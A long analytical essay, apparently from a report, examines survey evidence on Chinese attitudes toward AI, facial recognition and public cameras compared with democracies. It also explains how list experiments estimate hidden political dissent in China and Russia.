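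Chinese employers and app makers may actually push AI harder. But Brazilian employees use it at work just as much as Chinese employees, and only 49 percent of Brazilians who trust AI feel forced to use it.

Chinese respondents also gave nearly the same rating to everyone Edelman asked about. Eighty-eight percent trust their friends and family to tell the truth about generative AI, and 83 percent trust chief executives to do so. In the United States, the figures are 71 percent and 27 percent. The similar ratings in China probably reflect a general readiness to give high marks. The 87 percent who trust AI look less remarkable beside these figures.

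Japanese respondents, by contrast, tend to agree with few statements about AI, whether favourable or unfavourable. In Ipsos's survey, 46 percent are excited about AI and 29 percent are nervous, the lowest level of nervousness in the survey. Stanford HAI reports that Japan also had the highest share of "don't know" answers, at 18 percent, in a 2026 Ipsos and Google poll about AI companions. Part of the gap between China and Japan may therefore come from differences in how people answer surveys.

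One remedy is to subtract agreement with a negative statement from agreement with a positive one, so that a person who agrees with everything scores zero. The last column of the table shows the results. India scores zero, because 65 percent of Indians are excited and 65 percent are nervous. China scores more than 29 points, at least as high as South Korea, because at least 79 percent of Chinese respondents are excited and fewer than half are nervous. The scores still correlate with income at about −0.63, so habits of agreeing can't be the main reason poorer countries look more optimistic.

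Another way to avoid acquiescence is to make people choose between two statements instead of asking whether they agree with one. Edelman did this for several topics, and according to Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West*, at least 67 percent of Chinese respondents chose the hopeful option on climate change, working life, mental health, social divisions and poverty. Asked whether business leaders are honest with employees about job cuts, 61 percent chose "fully honest", compared with 30 percent in the United States. A careful respondent might still pick the answer that sounds more patriotic, but Chinese optimism is real enough to appear in several question formats, although the 87 percent figure probably overstates it. The 54 percent who embrace the growing use of AI may be a better measure of enthusiasm.

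### Growth, jobs and government

Economic growth may explain some of the pattern that income does not. China and Argentina have almost the same GDP per head, yet excitement about AI differs between them by at least 36 points. Most Chinese adults have seen their country become many times richer, with new technology arriving at each stage, while Argentines have lived through repeated crises. This explanation would also fit South Korea and Singapore, which grew fast within living memory, and Japan, which has long stagnated. It does not fit India, which has grown fast but still falls below the line.

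Ipsos has a similar explanation. The countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people think it will help the national economy. This is plausible but explains little, because someone who likes AI will probably say it is both exciting and good for the economy. The two questions may measure the same attitude.

Use at work is a better basis for comparison because people are reporting what they do. Chinese and Brazilian employees use AI at work equally often, as the first table shows, yet trust is 20 points higher in China, so use at work can't explain the gap. Even so, using AI may well make people like it. In Edelman's poll, people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas trusted it far more than those who saw no effect, though people who already trust AI may also be quicker to notice its help.

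Expectations about jobs also explain some of the difference in optimism between countries. Stanford HAI reports that people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore are more hopeful than others about how AI will affect their own jobs and the job market. In the poll by Ipsos and Google, 67 percent of Americans and 68 percent of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60 percent of people in Japan, South Korea, India and Mexico expected it to create more jobs than it destroys. But people in Japan are not especially excited about AI, despite their hopeful view of jobs.

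Trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly does not fully match excitement about AI. In Singapore 81 percent trust the government to do this, in Indonesia 76 percent, and in the United States only 31 percent, but in South Korea 46 percent trust the government and 69 percent are excited. China is missing from this chart. The closest figure is from Edelman, which found that 77 percent of people in China are comfortable with the government's use of AI. This question shows the largest gap between China and the other four countries in the first table. Edelman did not ask people in China whether government leaders tell the truth about generative AI, as it did elsewhere, and it also left out political leaning there. The survey therefore lacks Chinese answers to the questions most likely to reveal distrust of the authorities.

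National pride may also play a part. Public First found that people trust AI models from their own country most, and a Chinese respondent can think of successful Chinese products, while a German or a Brazilian will mostly think of foreign ones. But Americans trust AI less than any other nationality in Edelman's poll, even though American companies make many of the leading models.

### Optimism without Chinese censorship

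A country can be highly optimistic about AI without censoring as China does. This matters for the limited-information reading, in which people approve because the state hides bad news. In Indonesia, which has nothing like China's censorship, 80 percent of respondents are excited about AI. Trust is 67 percent in Brazil, where journalists are free to report on AI's failures. Two thirds of Indians are excited, though just as many are nervous.

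South Korea is an even better case because it also rules out poverty as an explanation. It is a rich democracy with a free press, yet it is 20 points more excited about AI than its income predicts, which is about the same as the minimum estimate for China's surplus. There is therefore no need to assume that censorship causes a surplus of that size in China.

The Chinese government promotes AI as a national project and controls the news, and it would be surprising if this had no effect on public optimism about AI. Two countries can be equally optimistic for different reasons, and without censorship the Chinese figure might be 75 percent, or 60. Comparing countries can't settle how large the effect is, because no country with a free press shares China's history.

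People can also lack information without censorship. In Indonesia, 91 percent say they have a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share in Ipsos's survey and 50 points above Japan's. Few experts would believe that Indonesians know that much more. Local media may have little to report yet about AI's harms, and companies that sell AI advertise everywhere. Indonesia is therefore evidence that optimism about AI doesn't require censorship, but it doesn't show that optimism there is well informed.

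Fear of answering honestly seems a weaker explanation for approval of AI than for approval of social credit. Saying that AI makes you nervous is not a criticism of the Party, and a fair number of Chinese respondents may have said they were nervous, though Stanford HAI's text gives only an upper limit of 50 percent. The 77 percent figure for the government's own use of AI deserves more suspicion because that question is more politically sensitive.

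### Chinese worries about AI

People who are optimistic about AI can also have fears about it. In Indonesia, where 80 percent are excited and 43 percent nervous, at least 23 percent must be both. The Chinese figures are consistent with a similar overlap. Ipsos thinks this combination has become more common worldwide.

Worry about being left behind is lower in China than in the other four countries in Edelman's poll. Telum Media gives the overall figure for China as 26 percent. Edelman found that the worry rises as income falls, from 21 percent in the richest quarter of Chinese respondents to 25 percent in the middle half and 36 percent in the poorest quarter. Even the poorest Chinese respondents are slightly less worried than the richest Germans, at 40 percent.

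Jobs are the most likely source of it. Most Chinese respondents think business leaders are honest about job cuts, but 39 percent think they are not. Roughly two thirds of Chinese employees told Edelman they would be more enthusiastic about AI if they were sure their employer was using it to raise productivity and not to eliminate jobs. The question is somewhat leading, and employees in the other countries answered similarly. But people who were not at all worried about their jobs would have little reason to want that assurance.

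The polls may miss some of the workers most threatened by automation. Across Edelman's five countries, 55 percent of employees in technology companies embrace AI at work. Among transport employees, only 20 percent embrace it and 35 percent reject it. These are averages over small groups, and Edelman does not break them down for China. Still, if Chinese drivers feel as drivers elsewhere do, an online panel with many office workers and few drivers will underestimate anxiety about automation.

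Among Chinese people who rarely or never use AI, 43 percent attributed this to trust issues, including worries about how companies use and protect their data. The figure in the United States was 70 percent. Another 40 percent of the Chinese group had no interest or no opportunity, and 15 percent found the technology intimidating.

Edelman asks about trust in AI and Ipsos about excitement, but neither question covers the larger dangers that AI researchers discuss, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. A respondent in Shanghai who trusts a chatbot to draft her letters would give the same answer whether she had strong views about these dangers or had never thought about them. High trust in AI is therefore no evidence that the Chinese public considers it safe from these dangers, or that the public would object to strict rules.

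## Facial recognition and public cameras in China and three democracies

People who trust chatbots may still object to street cameras that recognise them. Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing a face in an image or video with stored pictures. Phone makers, airports and police forces use it in many countries.

In August and September 2019, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel ran an online survey of 6,633 people aged 18 to 65 in China, Germany, Britain and the United States (*Between security and convenience*, 2021). They recruited respondents the same way Kostka had for her social credit survey. The table gives percentages for the 6,099 who had already heard of facial recognition.

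| | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it in general | 67 | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| Oppose it in general | 9 | 22 | 25 | 31 |
| Accept private use | 71 | 50 | 52 | 33 |
| Accept government use | 51 | 42 | 37 | 38 |
| Accept central government as operator | 60 | 47 | 35 | 37 |
| Accept private companies as operators | 17 | 20 | 30 | 15 |

A few of these numbers vary between or within publications. Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* (2020), an article about the survey, gives 47 percent for general acceptance in the United States. The 2021 paper gives British acceptance of private use as 30 percent in its discussion section but 50 percent in its results section, and 50 fits the other British figures better.

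### Phones and street cameras

"Private use" means personal use of the technology, for example to unlock a phone. China is 38 points ahead of Germany on private use but only 13 points ahead on government use. Its lead over Britain shrinks from 21 points to 9, and over the United States from 19 to 14. The 67 percent figure is therefore due in large part to people who find the technology convenient on their phones, and 51 percent is the better figure to quote in a discussion of state surveillance.

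Even the 51 percent figure may not be only about use by the state. *Facial Recognition* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same percentages from the same survey for a question about use "in public", which is probably the question behind the government row. Respondents could have been thinking of police cameras, but also of ticket gates or shop entrances.

On that question, 22 percent of Chinese respondents were opposed, while only 9 percent opposed facial recognition in general. If fear of the authorities were the main influence on the answers, we would expect open criticism to be rarest where the state is most involved, but here it is more common. Kostka and her co-authors concede that some cautious respondents may still have given false answers, though more than one in five evidently felt able to object.

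Respondents had different technologies in mind. A fifth of the Germans reported seeing facial recognition in streets and railway stations, though by 2019 only one German station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tested it. Most of them must have mistaken ordinary cameras for facial recognition. In China the technology was already familiar because Alipay customers could pay at a shop by smiling into a camera.

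Kostka told her university's magazine that she attributes Chinese acceptance mainly to habit. According to Freie Universität Berlin, 78 percent of Chinese respondents had knowingly come into contact with facial recognition, compared with 45 percent of Germans. The survey only partly supports this explanation. People in China who used the technology more often in private settings accepted it more, though they may have used it more because they liked it. How often people in China encountered it in public places made no significant difference to their acceptance, and Germans who encountered it more often in public accepted it less. Habit may explain why people are relaxed about face payment, but there is less reason to think it explains their views on street cameras.

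### What people expect the technology to do

The respondents also ticked the consequences they thought facial recognition would increase. The table gives the percentages Steinacker and colleagues report for the whole sample.

| | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 62 | 62 | 64 | 54 |
| Convenience | 65 | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| Efficiency | 56 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
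| Privacy violations | 31 | 39 | 44 | 48 |
| Surveillance | 27 | 53 | 52 | 62 |
| Discrimination | 3 | 16 | 16 | 15 |

Chinese respondents ticked 2.4 of these six consequences on average, the same as Americans and only slightly more than Britons and Germans, at 2.2. A habit of agreeing with everything seems to have inflated the Chinese answers about AI in Edelman's poll, but it can't explain these answers, because Chinese respondents differed in which consequences they ticked and hardly at all in how many.

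Kostka and colleagues conclude that people in all four countries think mainly of convenience and security, not surveillance, but the table supports this only for China. More Germans selected surveillance than any other answer, and in Britain and the United States it came second to security. The hope of greater security is about equally common in all four countries, so it can't explain why acceptance is higher in China, and convenience and efficiency are much more plausible explanations.

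Only 27 percent of Chinese respondents expected more surveillance. Some of the rest may have known little about how the state uses facial recognition, for example to track Uighurs, a Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Kostka points out that Chinese media praise the technology for helping to fight corruption but do not mention that the authorities also use it against citizens. Others may have thought it unwise to say they expected more surveillance.

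Respondents also answered a more pointed question, whether the government had used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way in the past. In China 13 percent said yes, 37 percent said no, and 50 percent said they didn't know. In the United States 54 percent said yes. The same two possibilities arise here, since Chinese respondents who said they didn't know may have read only censored news, or may have known more and chosen a safe answer.

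Chinese respondents who expected more surveillance were less likely to accept facial recognition in public, even after Steinacker and colleagues controlled for their other answers. These respondents apparently regarded surveillance as a drawback, which counts against the idea that Chinese people simply see being watched as a good thing, at least for the quarter who thought of surveillance. In Germany and Britain, people who expected more surveillance were more likely to accept the technology. Kostka suspects that some Western respondents associate the word "surveillance" with public safety.

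In all four countries, concern about privacy is associated with lower acceptance. In China, the odds of a more accepting answer were about an eighth as high among people who saw a threat to their own privacy as among those who saw none, and in Germany they were about a seventeenth as high. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2023), in *Under big brother's watchful eye*, conclude that privacy concerns had the largest influence on attitudes in every country. But fewer people in China than in the three democracies have these concerns, or admit to them.

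### The right to film people in public

Researchers have asked about ordinary cameras for longer, and in more countries, than about facial recognition. The World Values Survey (2023), a long-running international study of people's beliefs, includes a question on whether government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas. Kostka and her co-authors cite the share who answered "definitely" as 43 percent in China, 35 in Britain, 26 in Germany and 23 in the United States.

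That comparison leaves out everyone who answered "probably", so the next table includes them. It uses unweighted counts, which is probably why the American "definitely" share is a point lower. Totals may differ by a point because of rounding.

| | Definitely (%) | Probably (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 43 | 39 | 82 |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 35 | 43 | 77 |
| United States, 2017 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
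| Czechia, 2022 | 13 | 27 | 39 |
| Turkey | 8 | 19 | 28 |

Chinese respondents were about twice as likely as Americans to answer "definitely", a gap of 21 points. China looks much less unusual when "probably" answers are included, because the gap falls to 16 points and two thirds of American respondents also grant the government this right.

Taiwan is only five points behind China, and because it is a democracy with a free press, neither censorship nor fear can explain its answers. But when MERICS asked students about social credit schemes, Taiwan was well below the mainland. People may think a camera in a public square is fairly harmless, but not a score that decides who can board a train.

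Support also differs greatly among democracies. It is 27 points higher in the United States than in Czechia, a larger gap than the one between the United States and China. Support is lower still in Turkey, where 39.5 percent of respondents answered "definitely not". Turkish governments have jailed many critics, so authoritarian rule alone evidently doesn't produce public support for cameras.

The number of cameras doesn't explain attitudes either. Kostka and her co-authors cite estimates of 15.3 surveillance cameras per 100 people in the United States, 14.4 in China, 7.5 in Britain and 6.3 in Germany. Americans live with at least as many cameras per person as Chinese people do but are less willing to say the government has a right to them.

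Only 8 of the 3,036 Chinese respondents declined to answer this item. More might have refused if many had found it dangerous to answer, though a frightened person can also just agree. The item also doesn't mention facial recognition, and someone who accepts a camera that a guard watches for thieves may not accept one that identifies everyone who walks past.

### Why people accept face scans and still worry

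Chinese respondents express a lot of unease when surveys cover the details of facial recognition. In 2019 a personal information research centre at the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* (Nandu) surveyed about 6,100 people. Kostka and colleagues report that 83 percent wanted more control over their data and 75 percent wanted the option of using traditional identification instead of a face scan. The newspaper's headline was that more than 70 percent worried about leaks. Some people also sued companies that collected their facial data.

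These figures are compatible with 67 percent acceptance because they come from answers to different questions. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 42 percent would have both accepted facial recognition and wanted an alternative to it, because 67 and 75 add up to 42 more than 100. Someone in this group might pay for lunch by facial recognition because it is quick, but object to having no other way to enter her housing estate.

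The 2019 four-country survey shows the same overlap within a single sample. Thirty-one percent of Chinese respondents expected more privacy violations but only about 9 percent opposed the technology, so at least two thirds of those who expected violations did not oppose it. Many people seem to decide that the convenience is worth the risk.

Whom people fear also matters. A leaked photograph can end up with a fraudster, and in the four-country survey only 17 percent of Chinese respondents accepted private companies as operators, while 60 percent accepted the central government. In the three democracies, partnerships between government and companies were the most accepted, at 48 to 58 percent. A Chinese respondent can therefore worry about her data and still favour state cameras, if she expects the state to protect her from everyone else. This view isn't universal, since the MERICS students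 worried more about the government than about companies.

Resignation is another possible explanation for the high approval. Kostka suggests that many people in China feel helpless against government surveillance. Someone who thinks objecting is pointless may choose "somewhat accept" and mean little more than that they are used to facial recognition. The survey had no option for people who tolerate the technology without liking it.

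### Who the doubters are

In a 2023 article, Kostka studied "digital doubters", her term for citizens who clearly disapprove of government-run digital technologies. She puts their share at up to 10 percent in China, about 20 percent in Britain and the United States, and 30 percent in Germany. These rounded figures match the shares who somewhat or strongly opposed facial recognition in the 2019 survey, which her article gives as 9 percent in China, 23 percent in Britain, 26 percent in the United States and 32 percent in Germany.

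Her broader definition, which adds the neutral answers, puts the share of doubters at 34 percent in China, 53 in Britain, 56 in the United States and 63 in Germany. Germany's share is more than three times China's under the narrow definition, but less than twice China's under the broad one.

Neutral answers were slightly rarer in China, at 25 percent, than in the other three countries, at 29 to 31 percent. If many Chinese opponents had hidden their views by answering neutrally, neutral answers should have been more common there than in countries where people can object safely. But China has nearly three neutral respondents for every open opponent, while Germany has about one, so some of the Chinese neutral respondents may well be hiding opposition. Even if all of them were, two thirds of the sample would still have accepted the technology.

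Doubt about facial recognition depends mostly on whether people think it works. In all four countries, people who did not believe it improves security were more likely to doubt it. Not believing that it is convenient and efficient also predicted doubt nearly everywhere. Expecting privacy violations predicted doubt in the three democracies but not in China, where expecting surveillance predicted open opposition. Age, sex, income and education made little difference.

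Kostka and colleagues also found that people who trusted their government more were generally readier to accept facial recognition in public. In China 61 percent of respondents trusted government institutions a lot, compared with 23 percent in Germany and 10 percent in Britain and the United States. The correlation could reflect a sincere preference for cameras run by a government that people regard as competent. But nervous respondents would overstate both their trust and their acceptance, which would produce the same correlation.

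In China, 9 percent of respondents openly opposed facial recognition, compared with 2 percent for social credit. Kostka thinks a face scan is a more visible intrusion than the records behind a local credit scheme. The surveys took place a year apart and used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Chinese respondents distinguish between technologies rather than approving of whatever the state offers.

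### How far China differs

The four analyses of facial recognition by Kostka and her co-authors all use the same 2019 survey, so they can't confirm one another, and their figures predate the pandemic. Later studies of attitudes within countries point to similar influences. For example, *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies* (2025) reports that privacy considerations and familiarity with the technology are critical to explaining what people expect from police use of it.

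Poll results within democracies depend heavily on the question. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, 19 points more than accepted government use in the four-country survey. Trusting the police differs from accepting the technology, but this gap is larger than the 14-point gap between China and the United States on government use. Some groups of Americans also differed by more than 14 points. About 60 percent of white respondents trusted the police with the technology, compared with 43 percent of black respondents.

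British answers vary just as much by setting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, polled 4,109 adults in 2019. It found that 49 percent supported police use of facial recognition with appropriate safeguards, but 67 percent opposed its use in schools and 61 percent opposed it on public transport.

Outright rejection is a minority view in democracies as well. In Ipsos' *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition*, which covers 26 countries, 24 percent of respondents in Germany and 23 percent in Britain wanted to ban government use of AI and facial recognition entirely, and no country had more than a quarter who did. In Sweden, 30 percent would let the government use these technologies as much as needed, even at the risk of citizens giving up their privacy, compared with 10 percent in Japan.

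China and the three democracies therefore seem to differ mostly in degree, at least on cameras in public. The full breakdown of answers about facial recognition in public, reported by Steinacker and colleagues, shows this more clearly than the totals do.

| Use in public (%) | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly accept | 11 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Somewhat accept | 39 | 28 | 24 | 29 |
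| Neither | 28 | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| Somewhat oppose | 18 | 19 | 22 | 21 |
| Strongly oppose | 4 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Enthusiasts are no more common in China than in Britain or the United States, and mild opponents are nearly as common. If 17 of every 100 Chinese respondents had answered differently, China's distribution of answers could have matched Germany's. Chinese respondents differ much more from the others over what the technology is for, with gaps of at least 35 points for convenience and 25 for surveillance.

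Few Chinese respondents chose "strongly oppose." If ten of every hundred Chinese respondents had chosen it instead of "somewhat accept," the results would match the British ones to within a percentage point. The whole gap with Britain could therefore come from a modest number of respondents hiding their opposition or not knowing about abuses, though nothing in the survey shows that either happened on that scale.

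## List experiments and other indirect measures of hidden dissent

Direct survey questions can't distinguish people who hide their opposition from sincere supporters. To estimate how many people are hiding opposition, political scientists use list experiments, which let respondents express a risky opinion without stating it. List experiments in China have measured support for leaders and government, and their estimates of hidden dissent range from almost none to more than a quarter of respondents.

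### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, the researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. The control group sees a few harmless statements, and the treatment group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. In 2020, for example, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick gave Chinese internet users statements about eating out every day, the virtue of frugality and the love of nature. The treatment group also saw a statement of support for Xi Jinping's leadership, and a respondent who answered "two" did not reveal whether that statement was one of them.

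Since chance decides who is in which group, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often on average. If the treatment group has a higher average count, the added statement must be the reason. The estimate is therefore a subtraction:

share who agree with the sensitive statement = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

Suppose the treatment group's mean is 2.56 and the control group's is 1.90. The difference is 0.66, so an estimated 66 percent agree with the sensitive statement. If 94 percent agree when asked directly, the direct question overstates agreement by 28 points.

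*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a list experiment conducted in Russia in January 2015. Respondents counted how many politicians on a list they supported. The mean was 1.92 when the list included Vladimir Putin and 1.11 when it did not, which implies that 81 percent supported him. When asked directly, 86 percent said they did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

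List experiments are much less precise than direct questions, because people's views on the harmless statements add random variation to the counts. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.9²/1000 + 0.9²/1000), or about 8 percentage points. If 2,000 people answer a direct question and 94 percent agree, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/2000), or about 1 point. A list experiment would need about 115,000 respondents to match that.

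In the invented example, the true share could therefore be anywhere from 58 to 74 percent, and researchers could not distinguish an overstatement of five points from none. They can reduce the margin of error by giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on the first list for half the sample and on the second for the other half. Each respondent is then in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other.

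### What has to hold for the estimate to be right

The subtraction works only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change people's answers to the other statements. Survey researchers call a violation of this assumption a design effect. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) asked Chinese respondents how many of the following they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. For treatment groups, the list also included either the central government or their local government. If seeing "central government" on the list had led some people to count the police as well, the researchers would have mistaken the extra trust in the police for trust in the central government.

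List experiments also require people to report their count honestly, which is harder at the ends of the scale, where the count reveals their answer to every item. A floor effect occurs when someone who trusts nobody on the list, including the central government, says "one" instead of "zero" to be safe. The estimate of trust then comes out too high. A ceiling effect can occur when agreement is the risky answer, as with a statement about being afraid to protest. Someone who agrees with everything on that list may report one item fewer, and the estimate comes out too low.

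Researchers try to avoid both effects by choosing harmless items so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. In Nicholson and Huang's control groups, no more than 5.5 percent of respondents gave the lowest or highest possible answer. Even if everyone who answered zero distrusted the government and hid it, they would have raised the estimate of trust by at most 5.5 points.

A list can also be too predictable. Most people probably think frugality is a virtue and like nature, and few eat out every day, so most respondents should agree with exactly two of the harmless statements on Carter and her co-authors' list. That makes the estimate more precise, but it also means that an answer of "two" from someone in the treatment group looks a lot like a refusal to support Xi.

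### What researchers found in China

Wenfang Tang ran an early list experiment as part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample in person. Later researchers mostly surveyed people online. Li, Shi and Zhu (2018), in *The face of internet recruitment*, recruited respondents on Zhubajie, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments on common measures of support for the regime. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 internet users between April and June 2018, soon after China abolished the term limit for its president. Carter and her co-authors surveyed about 2,000 people in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November.

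Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, returned to face-to-face interviews. They compared a list experiment from a 2015 national household survey, with 12,156 respondents, with a direct question from a different national survey in 2014. The table shows how far direct answers exceeded the list estimates in each study.

| Study | Survey | Attitude | Overstatement (points) |
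|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in central government | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Face to face, 2014 and 2015 | Trust in county officials | 14 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | Trust in national leaders | 28 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | Confidence in central government | 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in central government | 14 |
| | | Trust in local government | 5 |
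| | | Support for ending the term limit | 23 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping | 25–30 |
| | | Government works for the people | 25–29 |
| | | China's system of government is best | about 35 |

In every study, direct answers were more favourable than list answers. Dai (2014), a Duke University thesis, also found self-censorship using a list experiment in Beijing. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled list experiments from many countries and estimated that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average.

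Some of the Chinese figures are less certain than they appear. Robinson and Tannenberg's working paper gives an overstatement of 16 to 22 points. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) gives 24.5 to 26.5 points for the version they published in 2019. Carter and her co-authors give their average as 28.5 points in their article's introduction but 25.5 in its conclusion. Their individual items fit the higher number better.

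They found support of 85 to 95 percent, depending on the item, when they asked directly, but 50 to 70 percent when they used list experiments. Nicholson and Huang used the same method and estimated trust in the central government at 77 percent, compared with 90 percent under direct questioning. The list estimates in both studies still show a majority, though only a bare one for the system of government.

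Tang may have found such a small gap because he measured a calmer period, or a population that trusts the government more than internet users do. Carter and her co-authors think his design did too little to hide respondents' individual answers. Some of his harmless items were facts that others could check, such as going to a sports match every week, and interviewers in face-to-face surveys have reported seeing people count items on their fingers. But face-to-face surveys can also produce larger gaps, such as the 14 points Li and colleagues found.

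Their gap is harder to interpret than the others because the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10. They counted 6 or more as trust, which gave 38 percent, compared with 23 percent in the list experiment. A different cut-off would have given a different gap. Carter and her co-authors' comparison has a milder version of the same problem. They counted "somewhat agree" as support, but someone who only somewhat agrees may not count the statement in a list, where the only choice is yes or no, so some of what looks like hidden opposition could be weak support.

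### Whether lists find too much dissent or too little

Carter and her co-authors regard their list estimates as an upper bound on support for the Communist Party. They argue that respondents who fear online monitoring may hide their views even in a list, in which case true support would be lower than the estimates. As a sign of this, they note that support in the lists was highest for the statement that names Xi, which is also the most dangerous to reject.

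That is weak evidence, because the direct answers in June 2020 came in the same order: 94 percent for Xi, 91 percent for the government working for the people and 86 percent for the system of government. A person can also support a leader without thinking that their country has the best political system in the world.

Monitoring may affect answers to a list experiment, even though a censor who reads the answer "two" learns no more than the researcher does. Respondents have probably never seen a list experiment and may not realize this. A person who already assumes she is being watched has little reason to trust an unfamiliar format, and she loses nothing by saying "three" instead of "two".

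Other errors can make support look too low. Counting agreements is harder than answering one question, and some people miss items when the list gets longer. Frye and colleagues call the result artificial deflation and tested for it with placebo lists, in which the added item is not sensitive. Russians have no obvious reason to hide a dislike of Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, so direct and list answers about him should match, but the table shows that they did not. The other names are Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union, and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate.

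| Added item | Date | Direct question (%) | List (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro | 2015 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Castro, among other politicians | June 2022 | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Castro, among everyday statements | June 2022 | 54 | 23 | 31 |

In June 2022, Putin's support was 84 percent when interviewers asked directly and 63 percent in a list experiment using politicians, a gap of 21 points. The same format produced a gap of 14 points for Castro, whom respondents had little reason to fear criticizing, so only the remaining 7 points of Putin's gap might reflect fear. In lists of everyday statements, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves no excess to attribute to fear. Frye and colleagues conclude, with some hesitation, that Putin was probably about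 as popular as the polls suggested.

Artificial deflation is a serious problem for the larger Chinese estimates. Carter and her co-authors used lists of everyday statements, the format that did worst in Russia. There, it lowered measured support for a harmless foreigner by more than the entire average gap that Carter's team found. Nicholson and Huang's article describes no placebo list to check for deflation. Some of the experiments behind Blair, Coppock and Moor's 14-point average are Frye and colleagues' from 2015, so that average may include artificial deflation too.

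Still, the Russian placebo gaps can't simply be subtracted from the Chinese ones, because the Russian interviews were face to face and most of the Chinese studies were online. Frye and colleagues cite an online study in Russia in which a similar list made Putin look more popular than he was.

Guessing is a different kind of error. Suppose some respondents don't read the list and pick any possible number with equal probability. With three items their average answer is 1.5, and with four items it is 2, so guessers alone produce a difference of 0.5, or 50 percent support. If a share g of all respondents guess, the result is:

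list estimate = (1 − g) × true share + g × 0.5

If true support were 94 percent and half the sample guessed, the list estimate would be 72 percent. The researcher would find that direct questions overstated support by 22 points, even though nobody had hidden their views.

As many as half of respondents may count carelessly in a list experiment. Carter and her co-authors asked people directly whether they enjoyed hiking, enjoyed travel and preferred city life, and later put the same items in a list. By this test, about half of the respondents were not counting carefully. The main results hardly changed when the researchers dropped them, so carelessness is less likely to explain the whole gap. Careless respondents may also be off by one rather than guess wildly, which would distort the results less.

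Respondents who guess can pull a list experiment's estimate towards 50 percent but not past it. Nicholson and Huang's list put support for ending the term limit at about 37 percent, compared with 60 percent in direct answers, so guessing alone can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues' estimate for county officials fell from 38 to 23 percent, whereas guessing would have raised it. The other possible explanations for these drops are hidden dissent, respondents missing items on the list, chance, and differences between surveys.

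A question about protest suggests that missed items are not the only source of error. In the 2020 surveys, 64 percent of respondents in June said directly that they would not protest against the government, and only 8 percent of these gave fear as the reason. The list experiment estimated that nearly 40 percent of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting. Missed items lower every list estimate, so they can't explain why this one is higher than the direct answers.

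But the direct question also made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies as their reason, whereas someone who felt both could count the fear statement in the list. Guessing would also have raised such a low figure. If half the sample had guessed, the list would have shown about 28 percent even if only 5 percent were afraid. The 40 percent probably includes some real fear, but less than the comparison suggests.

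Nicholson and Huang argue that high trust in the central government is largely genuine. Their respondents used the list to express reservations, since an estimated 77 percent trusted the central government but less than half supported ending the term limit. If people had been too frightened to answer a list honestly, they should have been at least as careful about a change that allowed Xi to stay in power indefinitely. This is a good argument against the idea that lists miss most dissent, but a weaker one against artificial deflation, which could have lowered both figures. The margin of error is also too wide to show that supporters of the change were a minority.

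Nicholson and Huang also looked at respondents who had answered "neither support nor oppose" when asked directly about the term limit. In the list experiment, an estimated 44 percent of them supported ending it. This has some bearing on the fifth of Kostka's respondents who were neutral about social credit, whom she counts as possible doubters. Nicholson and Huang think most neutral answers concealed opposition, but people with no opinion would also have left the item out of their count. And 44 percent is a large share of supporters for a group that might be taken for hidden opponents.

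### Fear, manners and exam answers

Direct and list answers can differ for reasons other than fear of the police. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression, and found that people who do this a lot overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Self-monitoring made no significant difference to the gap for trust in local government or for the term limit. Many people may feel that it is improper to distrust the central government.

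Truex, who studies Chinese politics at Princeton, has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer. He passes on a warning from the economist Yasheng Huang that some Chinese respondents treat a survey like an exam and look for the standard answer. A list experiment asks only for a count, which has no standard answer, so it would remove the effect of this habit along with the effects of fear and politeness. The researcher could not tell which of the three had produced the gap between the direct answers and the list estimate.

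Other experiments cast doubt on fear as the main cause. In a study by Xuchuan Lei and Jie Lu, Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when the researchers told them the survey had links to the Communist Party. We would expect this result if people weren't afraid, but also if they assumed from the start that the authorities could see their answers.

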